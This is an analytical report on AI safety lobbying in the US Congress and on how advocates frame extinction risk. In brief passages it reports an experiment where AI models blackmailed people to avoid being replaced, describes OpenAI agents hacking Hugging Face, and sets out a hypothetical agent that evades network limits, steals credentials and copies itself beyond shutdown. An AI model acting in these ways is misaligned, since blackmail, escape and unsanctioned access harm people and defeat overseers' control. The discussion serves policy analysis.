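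Carson first directed the provision at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who had already asked about the subject, took it up. It nearly passed, but DARPA objected. Carson learned that the agency avoids problems other people have already tried to solve and dislikes being told what to work on. A second attempt also failed, partly because few people in Congress understood the question. In the third year, the Senate's forums on AI made the subject topical, and the provision passed after Carson's side redirected it to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

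The provision required a report, which agencies typically get 180 days or a year to produce. Carson later learned that DARPA had meanwhile started its own programme on the problem. He gives much of the credit to his three years of pushing. He may be right, but nobody at DARPA told him so, and the agency likes to choose its own problems and could have noticed interacting AI agents without him. Unlike most safety bills, his provision gave companies little reason to fight it, because it required one office to study one question. Carson contrasts it with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on large AI models that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others opposed because it directly affected their business.

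### Akash Wasil's meetings in May and June 2023

In the spring of 2023 Akash Wasil, later an author of the paper on AI emergencies, was working on policy at the Center for AI Safety. He asked 10 to 20 people in AI governance whether he should talk to Congress. Most had never spoken to a congressional staffer. Several encouraged him, but one prominent figure told him not to go. The worry was that a clumsy advocate would damage the cause. Wasil went anyway, with his employer's permission, and held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in two months. He describes the meetings in Orpheus and hath's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a written interview from December 2023 in which he goes by Orpheus.

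He got the meetings by sending a short mass email to staffers who worked on technology. In it, he described the Center's work and mentioned that he was preparing a response to a request for comments on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency. The number of replies impressed him. He met mostly legislative assistants and correspondents, along with a few legislative directors, and staffers introduced him to two members of Congress.

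Wasil usually introduced himself, mentioned the extinction statement (after it was published), outlined his ideas and paused for questions. Staffers asked him to say more about extinction, what to do about deepfakes, and how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. Many were grateful to have someone explain what a language model was. They also kept asking for draft legislation, particularly for the licensing system he proposed, but he had none.

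Wasil had expected staffers to dismiss extinction as science fiction, but few had firm opinions and some were already worried. The worried staffers seldom planned to do anything themselves, though they were glad somebody else was thinking about it. About a tenth of the offices said their member was considering introducing a bill or taking a leading part in someone else's. By the end of the trip, Wasil could name about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill. He thinks finding them was probably the trip's most useful result.

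Four people is a small number for 50 to 70 meetings, although one committed aide in the right office can matter more than dozens of polite ones. Like García Martínez, Wasil did not treat politeness as success, and he paid more attention to the minority of aides who introduced him to colleagues, sent him drafts or came back with questions.

If he were starting again, he would bring a draft bill, a one-page summary and business cards. He would make his response to the agency, which ran to more than 20 pages, much shorter. He would also say more about loss of control and superintelligence, which he had listed among other dangers without emphasising them. He thought Congress had not yet made up its mind about AI, and he did not know how long that would last.

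### The campaign against licensing

Interest in a licensing system for AI lasted less than a year in some congressional offices. Such a system would require developers to get government permission before training or releasing the most powerful models. The idea had looked plausible in 2023 partly because not all of the industry resisted regulation. According to Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI had come to Washington to support broad rules.

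IBM and Meta led a loosely coordinated campaign against strict AI safety rules. Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, some smaller AI companies and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch also took part. They argued that AI was more a business opportunity than a threat to human existence, and that such rules would hand America's lead to China.

In 2023, Ted Lieu called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI and signed the extinction statement. A year later he was co-chairing the House task force on AI. He told Politico that fear of the most advanced models was not enough to justify legislation, and that he would need to know what harm Congress was trying to stop. The task force's Republican chair, Jay Obernolte, had spent months talking to IBM and its allies. He called licensing "the wrong path" and said his colleagues had become more realistic about the danger.

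The timing suggests that the lobbying worked, but it doesn't show how much effect it had. Obernolte might have opposed licensing without IBM's help. Lieu had asked a reasonable question that the statement does not answer, so the advocates had left their opponents an opening. Neither man's position was permanent, since both introduced bills on advanced AI in July 2026.

The number of people making the industry's case grew quickly. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts 1,332 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2022, 3,101 in 2024 and 3,570 in 2025, the last being more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Many also lobbied on other subjects, and some presumably only wanted AI contracts for their clients, so the total overstates the opposition to safety rules. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies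 Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

Like Wasil, industry lobbyists patiently explained a confusing technology to congressional offices. Academics quoted by Sludge (2026) thought that this gave the lobbyists an edge over impartial policy groups. Aides start to call a lobbyist who returns every month with an answer to their latest question. By early 2026, White House and congressional aides said that senior Republican staff regularly called Andreessen Horowitz before anyone else outside government when considering moves that could affect companies' AI plans (Bloomberg Law, *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy*, 2026).

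The companies do not all want the same thing, and some have changed their minds more than once. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that OpenAI contacted congressional offices on 9 September 2026 to urge them to act, as part of a campaign for mandatory national safety requirements.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) tried to provide the draft bill that Wasil had lacked. Four volunteers with no political experience launched it in June 2023, and it began hiring professionals that winter. Its 501(c)(4) tax status allowed it to lobby for particular laws and endorse candidates. Most of what outsiders know about its work comes from a public fundraising appeal in May 2025 by Green-Lowe, a former product-safety lawyer, who had an incentive to present it favorably.

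CAIP wanted laws that would make companies less likely to build or release extremely dangerous AI. It concentrated on Congress because federal law can override state law, and because Congress rarely repeals laws it has passed, whereas a new president can cancel an executive order, as happened to President Biden's order on AI.

Its model bill, the Responsible AI Act, came out in April 2024. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to pay for private audits. A small government office would check the audits and could block a release if it found one inadequate. Green-Lowe reasoned that outside evaluators had little bargaining power while audits were voluntary. Companies often gave them an early version of a model and too little time, and an evaluator who complained might not be invited back. A company that could not release its product without an adequate audit would have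 to cooperate.

Under the bill, the largest data centres would also have to know who their customers were, and wholesalers would have to report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter. Groups of people could sue if an AI disaster cost them at least $1 billion. The government could intervene immediately when an AI system was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control. A revised version in April 2025 relied more on private auditors and less on officials, to make it more acceptable to Republicans.

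CAIP did not ask for a pause. When its staff raised a ban on superintelligence research, congressional aides stared blankly and the meeting soon ended. Proposing mandatory audits got them invited back. Green-Lowe argued that the bill would still make a pause easier to impose later, because the government would already know who owned the chips and employ people who understood them.

By May 2025 CAIP had held 406 congressional meetings, with about six full-time staff on average and never more than ten. It had two lobbyists to cover Congress's 535 voting members and some 250 committees and subcommittees. Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. But 406 meetings in 23 months is about 53 a quarter, so he must have meant either a much shorter list of important offices or a pace that CAIP reached only near the end.

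One of the questions CAIP heard most often from congressional offices was what some other group thought of its policy. Offices prefer to support bills that might pass, so they want to know who supports and opposes them. CAIP cultivated contacts in industry and academia partly to be able to answer. It also brought 14 university teams to the Capitol in February 2025 to demonstrate AI risks to staffers, and Representative Bill Foster spent half an hour at the exhibits.

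Green-Lowe admits that even an unwelcome group can usually get a meeting or two with a junior correspondent, because agreeing is easier than giving offence. As evidence of influence, he instead cites three congressional offices that accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, none of which passed. Some of the edits strengthened a safety office or protected its financial independence. He does not name the congressional offices because that would breach Washington etiquette, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

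Other results are smaller but easier to verify. Three offices quoted CAIP in press releases for bills it had endorsed. CAIP was the only listed supporter of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop ways for synthetic DNA sellers to check their customers. Several offices invited CAIP to suggest AI measures for the 2026 defence and spending bills, and it submitted 15.

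Green-Lowe did not claim to have changed any law. He expected Congress to act only after a mass movement had formed or an AI disaster had frightened its members, and he wanted a tested plan and friendly staff in place by then. He thought the AI safety movement had wasted the alarm of spring 2023 because it had neither. This is a sensible reason to lobby early, but it means CAIP could have lobbied for years without anyone being able to tell whether it was succeeding.

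### Why it closed

CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year, nearly all of it for salaries and health insurance. Meta alone spent 15 times as much on lobbying in 2024. In May 2025 CAIP had about $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of the month. Its appeal for funds did not raise enough, and it closed that year.

In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. In 2025 Green-Lowe asked eight funders for money without success, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He says none gave a specific criticism of CAIP's work. They told him they had found more promising projects, no longer thought politics was an effective way to promote AI safety, or had heard from others that CAIP was not worth funding.

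A former CAIP employee later put some of the blame on the organisation. It had hired too fast, ended up with people in the wrong jobs and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two of the founding team left early. The employee had first suspected funders of opposing advocacy altogether but changed their mind after talking to people who knew them. Funders supported some advocacy, but they set a very high standard because they feared that bad lobbying would make AI safety a partisan issue or produce a harmful law.

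Open Philanthropy's grants fit this account. Open Philanthropy had recommended a large contribution to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also lobbies Congress on AI. Green-Lowe associated that group with more moderate bills, such as ones funding voluntary standards. Open Philanthropy was evidently willing to fund lobbying, though perhaps not to support CAIP's demands or team.

Politics may also have contributed, though the two readers who suggested this were speculating. One, a government-relations professional who commented on the appeal, suspected that press coverage tying AI safety groups to their wealthy donors had made the donors nervous. The other thought that funders with stakes in AI companies might avoid groups that could slow those companies down, but noted that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had supported CAIP.

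CAIP's internal mistakes are the best documented of these explanations, but many date from when it was raising money easily. They explain a sudden collapse in 2025 only if funders were slow to hear about them. The new administration took office that January, which might explain why some funders had lost faith in politics.

### ControlAI's American programme

ControlAI started briefing Congress in mid-2025, soon after CAIP's appeal. It asks for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, the kind of request that had ended CAIP's meetings. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher, runs the programme.

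Andrea counted more than 90 congressional offices briefed by March 2026. In June, ControlAI reported a total of more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and staff. The volunteers' *Cheat Sheet* refers to lessons from more than 140 congressional briefings, but the article it recommends is García Martínez's account of briefing 140 lawmakers. She works with British parliamentarians, whom the volunteers seem to have mistaken for members of Congress.

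| Campaign | Period | Congressional meetings | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil | May–June 2023 | 50 to 70 | licensing |
| CAIP | June 2023 – May 2025 | 406 | mandatory audits |
| ControlAI | mid-2025 – June 2026 | over 100 | global ban on superintelligence |

Working alone, Wasil averaged at least 25 meetings a month, compared with CAIP's 18 or so. But he was mostly meeting junior people for the first time, while CAIP was also drafting a bill and holding repeat meetings with legislative directors and committee lawyers. ControlAI's total combines members with staff and does not show how many agreed with it, so it cannot be compared with the group's conversion rate in Britain. It does show that a group can ask for a ban and still get meetings, though AI was a much bigger subject in Washington by 2026 than in CAIP's time.

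### Whether to pay for advocacy or research

CAIP's closure intensified a debate about how donors should divide their money. The former employee guessed that direct lobbying received about 2.5 per cent of AI safety funding, or $20 million out of $800 million a year, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 1 to 15 per cent. Tax law explains some of the imbalance, because Americans cannot deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4) organisation and many foundations cannot give to one.

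In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, made the fullest case for moving money and people from research to advocacy. He argues that governments already know of useful measures, such as outside testing and compulsory incident reporting, but do not impose them because few influential officials believe in the danger. He thinks officials don't believe in it because nobody has talked seriously with them about it, and that this is because the field rewards people for writing papers. He acknowledges that CeSIA itself does advocacy.

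Some of his evidence consists of counts that others can check. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. Green-Lowe, who was arguing for more money for advocates, counted about 202 full-time research posts and 56 advocacy posts in American AI governance, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The counts show that industry has better access and that researchers outnumber advocates, but not that an extra advocate would achieve more than an extra researcher.

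Few organisations raised loss of control or extinction in a United Nations consultation on AI. Segerie also searched the 1,534 submissions and found the word "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A reader objected that people can describe a danger in other words, used an AI model to classify the same submissions, and found 108 (7 per cent) that raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie then rechecked them and found about nine that mentioned extinction or a comparable disaster.

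His figures for Congress are less consistent. He writes that 40 members had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023, and that the number had doubled roughly every five and a half months. That rate can't have held for the whole period, because even starting from one member, it would have produced about 150 by mid-2026.

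Two of his most important numbers are estimates. Based on his own experience, mostly in Europe and international bodies, he believes that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He also cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who guessed that a strong international agreement would cut the risk of an AI takeover from 45 per cent to 7 per cent. Greenblatt has since raised the second figure to about 19 per cent. Even if Greenblatt is right, his estimate gives the value of an agreement that governments have already reached and enforced, and a donor needs to know how much a lobbyist would help to bring one about.

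Segerie cites research by Broockman and Kalla, who found that ten-minute doorstep conversations moved voters' attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Segerie concludes that one half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff will achieve almost nothing, so advocates must repeat the message and funders should pay several groups to deliver it. A sceptical funder could instead conclude that the money should be spent elsewhere. Neither conclusion is secure, because officials may respond differently from voters approached at home.

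Wasil's experience also complicates the argument, because the worried staffers he met had heard the message but lacked a reason to act on it. In reply to Segerie, one professional advocate similarly argued that American politicians want votes and campaign money, so changes in their beliefs will be very hard to turn into policy while voters and donors want something else.

Some defenders of research reply that, until recently, AI governance specialists had few concrete requests to make of government, and somebody had to work them out. Another argument for research is that current safety tests may become obsolete, for instance if AI systems keep learning after their release. Segerie answers that governments would discover through compulsory testing and incident reports that the old methods had stopped working.

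A useless paper may waste only its author's time, but some funders fear that lobbying could cause a partisan fight or produce a harmful law. Segerie replies that AI policy is already partisan and existing regulation already flawed, although both could get worse. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, thinks early legislation is likely to fix the wrong approach in place. Segerie attributes their disagreement to different views of the probability of disaster. He says waiting is more dangerous than a clumsy law if that probability is close to 50%, while Ball considers it low.

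Segerie does not want research to stop, and he relies on it in his own meetings. He shows policymakers the results of an experiment in which leading AI models, placed in a fictional company, resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. He had thought the field already had enough such demonstrations, but this one proved more useful than the others.

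## Whether to speak openly of human extinction

Advocates who get a meeting have to decide how openly to talk about extinction. Many people in the field think AI may kill everyone, and they know this can sound far-fetched to someone hearing it for the first time. Some say it anyway, while others talk about bioweapons, jobs or children and bring up extinction late or never. The two groups often share the same fear but disagree about which approach is more likely to lead to a useful law.

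### The case for saying it plainly

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues for speaking candidly about extinction. His first premise is that people are good at reading social cues, so if an advocate seems embarrassed to mention extinction, the listener infers that the belief is embarrassing. Soares thinks the embarrassment is unnecessary as well as harmful, since Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies have voiced the same fear.

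Soares also assumes that legislators respond to the danger they hear about, so an advocate who describes a lesser danger will get a law suited to that lesser danger. His example is SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He says it would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to name the extinction threat and demand rules strong enough to avert it. He thinks listeners become suspicious when people who expect everyone to die ask only for annual reports, because the request doesn't match the danger.

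Soares and a friend who helped draft the bill drew opposite lessons from its failure. The friend thought the bill was slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have become law. Soares replies that critics of regulation were not talking about extinction. Senator Ted Cruz said that rules would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance said that they would protect established companies from new competitors. To Soares, this shows that the diluted message had not got through. But politicians choose arguments that appeal to their supporters, and Cruz might have said the same after hearing the full case about extinction. Soares concedes that the episode fits both views.

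His other evidence is mostly personal. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest remark any of them made was that future AI might help Iran learn to make nuclear material. The official answered that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start within three years. Soares also asked seven national security professionals to endorse the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but when Soares wrote his essay, none of them would do so in public.

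Seven people whom the authors chose to approach can't represent a profession, and an endorsement may mean only that the endorser thinks the book is worth reading. The friend who worked on SB 1047 found the endorsements surprising but pointed out that candour might work in 2025 even if it wasn't the right choice in 2023. AI had improved a great deal in between, and that may have persuaded people more than how anyone talked about the risk.

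ControlAI, which Andrea says informs lawmakers "without mincing words", has another reason for candour. García Martínez says its briefings aim to create common knowledge of the extinction risk, meaning that everyone knows about it and knows that the others know too. An MP who worries privately may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and a public list of worried colleagues removes some of that fear. A list of MPs concerned about bioweapons would not have the same effect. ControlAI's briefers speak more plainly about extinction than they ask their supporters to. One in three of the parliamentarians García Martínez first briefed signed the campaign statement, which at least shows that plain speaking need not put lawmakers off.

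### The case for starting with familiar harms

The rival argument is that an unknown advocate has little credibility, so a staffer who hears an outlandish claim in the first five minutes may discount everything that follows, including the parts that are easy to check. An advocate who has been useful on a smaller problem can raise the larger one later. The argument also depends on legislatures being able to extend modest rules. Once a government has inspectors and a reporting system for one danger, it can use them to look for another. The Center for AI Policy made roughly this case for mandatory audits as a step towards a possible pause.

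*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues against building public campaigns around extinction, because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. It recommends that campaigners raise concern about jobs and children instead, and use the resulting demand for regulation to obtain measures that also reduce the worst risks.

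An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, so they saw each message about three times. Messages about jobs scored highest. Those about children scored nearly as high and had the most consistent results. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Extinction came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

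Forcing people to choose makes the ranking clear, but it can't show whether the message in last place persuades anyone. With only three messages per theme, one bad sentence can also lower a theme's average. This happened to mental health, where a line about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt reality did badly. Trippenbach and colleagues are also advocates themselves. Their focus groups suggest a problem with the winning theme, jobs. People cared about their jobs but seldom saw losing one as political, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

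*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is a counterexample because it roused the public. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War, whereas nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe.

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious held two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to rate a script as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script backed its claims about catastrophic risks with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with a real incident, in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, many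 were horrified, and they stopped dismissing the future dangers as scaremongering.

The firm had changed other parts of the script, including adding an open admission that the subject sounds like science fiction, so the story may not be the only cause of the result. The firm gives no sample size and does not say who paid. Still, the result matters for ControlAI's briefers, who open with the names of eminent signatories. Those names may persuade a British peer who knows some of the signatories but not an American conservative who distrusts technology executives.

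The script that worked best started with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to Hugging Face, and then said openly that AI might threaten humanity by itself. Advocates can therefore start with a familiar harm without hiding the larger fear, although much of the debate over candour treats starting with one as hiding the other. Engagious also found in July that participants supported all six of the proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. An advocate who wants only those policies could leave extinction out, but one who wants a ban on superintelligence would have to mention it, because jobs and data centres give no reason to ban that particular technology.

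People can also believe in the danger without making it a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, 27 per cent of whom thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 per cent of all voters put AI among their two most important issues, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not. Speaking openly about extinction may therefore convince people of the risk without leading them to act on it.

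### What a bioweapons rule would leave undone

Some advocates think that campaigning without mentioning extinction does more harm than not campaigning at all. The online essay *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* argues that a law passed for other reasons can make it harder to pass one that addresses extinction risk.

Suppose a government forbids companies to release any model that users can trick into helping them make a pathogen. A company improves its safeguards and removes dangerous virology from the training data. Government testers try to extract a recipe, fail, and allow the release. The rule has kept a would-be terrorist from getting a capable assistant. But it still allows the company to train a much larger model and use it for AI research, and a model that resists correction could pass every test about pathogens. The rule also applies only at release, so it would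 not have covered the test that OpenAI itself was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

This shows only that the rule is incomplete. To prove that it does harm, the essay must also show that it gets in the way of a better rule. Advocates seeking the better rule would have to go back to officials who think they have dealt with AI, persuade them that a second, quite different danger exists, and explain why they kept quiet about it the first time. Everyone who supported the original law might need persuading again, and companies that had spent heavily to comply would feel cheated. A newspaper might also report that the bioweapons experts had been worried about something else all along.

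The sequence is plausible, but the essay gives no example of a narrow safety law that blocked a broader one. Its author has added two notes reporting a change of mind. Readers who disagreed thought flawed regulation would at least establish AI as an industry that needs oversight, and that a government with some experience of regulating AI would respond better to a serious accident.

One reader supposed an 80 per cent chance that AI will improve slowly enough to give warnings. A gradual strategy that works half the time in that case, and never if progress is sudden, has a 40 per cent chance of success overall. The reader compared it with a strategy that has a 5 per cent chance whether progress is slow or sudden. With those success rates, the gradual strategy is better whenever the chance of slow progress exceeds 10 per cent. But the two sides disagree about the 5 per cent, since Soares thinks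 candour works far better than that. The reader also assumed that a failed gradual strategy leaves things no worse.

Much of the feared harm comes from concealing the worry about loss of control, and an advocate can avoid it by supporting the pathogen rule while saying that the rule does nothing about loss of control. The advocate will lose some credibility with listeners who find loss of control absurd, but can raise the subject a year later without having to explain why they hadn't mentioned it before.

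### The charge of distraction

Other critics want less talk of extinction whether or not it wins votes. In 2023 the editors of *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The Washington Post quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research. These critics were worried about harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and false information, and feared that talk of a speculative disaster would draw attention away from them.

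The criticism returned in September 2026, after Altman, Amodei and Musk called for slower development and an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that the executives' talk is convenient for them whether or not they believe it, which she does not claim to know. It came just as Americans of both parties were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms, and she expects the people who profit from AI to profit also from money spent on making it safe.

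IBM and Meta played down the danger of extinction when they lobbied Congress, which would have made little sense if such fear protected them from regulation. A company that presents itself as more careful than its rivals might still gain from the fear. So the charge is more plausible against particular firms than against the industry as a whole.

Critics also complain that the claim is too vague to legislate about. In a CNN report that Scripps News carried that September, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that a scientific claim must be one that evidence could disprove. Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, thinks policy needs a chain of physical evidence. He compared making a virus to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole. He added that blueprints for chemical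 weapons are freely available online, but laws and controls on supplies still stop most people from making them.

Soares replied that the details hardly matter, because an AI system that could improve itself would find methods nobody has imagined. A person can reasonably expect to lose to a much stronger opponent without knowing how. But legislators can't write a law against a method nobody has imagined. ControlAI's licensing plan avoids this problem by regulating computing power, though it still depends on legislators accepting that more computing power brings the danger closer.

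### What the survey experiments found

Researchers can test whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries, at least in individuals. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and ideology.

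Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, either all about existential risk, all about immediate harms or all about benefits, except for a control group that saw none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great the impact would be. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines.

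| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
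| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The researchers adjusted it upwards because they tested 69 hypotheses, some of which would look significant by chance. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

If existential headlines distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Most ratings rose slightly, and only one fell. That drop, 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in the second experiment, was the largest change and narrowly missed statistical significance, but it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. Five headlines did not change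 that order, which suggests that advocates who begin with present harms begin with something listeners already believe.

The results are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, but much weaker evidence about legislatures. A participant can rate two dangers highly without giving anything up, while a committee that holds a hearing on superintelligence has one fewer day for biased hiring software. The critics of 2023 worried mostly about what newspapers, funders and governments would neglect, which a questionnaire completed just after reading headlines doesn't measure. Legislators also hear from lobbyists, party leaders and their own staff.

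Audiences may also start from different beliefs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that used the wording of the 2023 extinction statement. In a national poll in July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement, compared with about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The dates and methods differ, but a gap of about 30 points is a reason not to assume that one audience will respond like another.

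### What officials believe

The most direct evidence about security officials comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 practitioners and experts between 30 April and 15 July 2026, of whom 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, but they disagreed widely, with the middle half of answers ranging from 15 to 75 per cent. One in four put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 at 10 per cent or more.

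The survey closed several days before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so these answers were not a reaction to it. They suggest that mentioning loss of control will not necessarily shock people like the respondents. Loss of control was not their main concern, however. When they ranked threats to national security, 72 per cent put misuse by adversaries in their top three, and 39 per cent included humans gradually giving up control to AI.

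The respondents were probably more worried than their colleagues. The institute recruited them through professional networks and their own recommendations, and 93 per cent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, supported the project. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may contain too many people with an interest in the risks. They report that 61 per cent of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe "at or above" the level they found acceptable, and elsewhere they say most respondents think the risk exceeds their limit. The 61 per cent figure alone does not show this, because it would include anyone who gave the same number, such as 2 per cent, for both the risk and the limit.

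Elected officials outside Washington have answered broader questions. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent, and from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent. Few of these officials can have been briefed by an AI safety group, so events alone can shift politicians' opinions a long way. The officials worried most about surveillance and misinformation, and 52 per cent felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

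Hatz and colleagues also found that Democrats and Republicans largely agreed about the risks and benefits but differed over what government should do. This suggests that candour about the danger may not settle the policy. Soares himself gives the example of Vance, who understood the danger but still had a reason not to act on it. After Vance had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development gets out of hand, an interviewer asked him whether the US government could pause if that began to happen. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

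Surveys that ask national legislators about extinction are hard to find. A poll of congressional aides, reported in the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), found that 57 per cent wanted a combination of federal and state rules on AI. That finding is about who should regulate AI, not how dangerous it is. *What Washington Says About AGI* used one language model to look up the public statements of every member of Congress and another to score their concern about existential risk. It calls such summaries subjective and noisy. Even a perfect score would measure only what members are willing to say in public, and Soares has met some who say much more in private, over dinner.

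## Making the case to defence and intelligence officials

Security framing means presenting AI risk as a threat to the nation, in the terms that defence and intelligence officials use. These officials work for agencies with fixed duties, so they want to know who or what the threat is, what it can do, how much warning they would have and which agency would respond. An advocate can easily answer those questions for a terrorist who uses AI to make a pathogen. Loss of control is harder to explain because there may be no enemy. This may be one reason the practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed ranked it well below misuse by adversaries.

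### From an escaped AI agent to a request

Analysts who assess a possible invasion ask whether the enemy has enough ships, whether it wants to attack, how good the coastal defences are and what an attack would destroy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a book for policymakers funded by the Future of Life Institute, applies much the same method to AI. It divides risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, and assesses the threat from AI in terms of capability, intent and control. Intent is hard to assess because developers cannot reliably tell what goals an AI system has. Control is easier to check. An official can ask whether the operators can see what the system is doing and switch it off.

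Suppose a company lets an AI agent run experiments on its servers overnight. Without being told to, the agent gets around the limits on its internet access, steals a customer's login details and copies itself to machines at a cloud provider. The copy keeps running after the company shuts down the original. The table compares how an official might assess the agent with how the same official would assess foreign hackers.

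| Official's question | Foreign hackers | Escaped AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what is the threat? | A foreign government or criminal gang | An AI system that no person is directing |
| What can it do? | Roughly what it did in earlier attacks | Roughly what it did in the company's tests, if they were thorough |
| What does it want? | Secrets, money or disruption | Perhaps only to finish its task |
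| What warning would there be? | Intercepted messages, familiar malware | Odd network traffic, unexplained use of computing power, worried employees |
| Who responds? | The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency | Probably the same agencies, though the lead is less clear |

An advocate who goes straight from here to human extinction leaves the official with nothing to do. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests more manageable requests. These include having AI companies help update the incident response playbooks of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects essential American networks, and holding regular joint exercises between government and companies. The advocate could ask the official responsible for the playbooks to add a case in which the intruder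 is an AI agent that nobody controls, and then to rehearse it with the companies. The participants would have to work out who can order a cloud provider to switch off its machines, and what to do if the machines are abroad.

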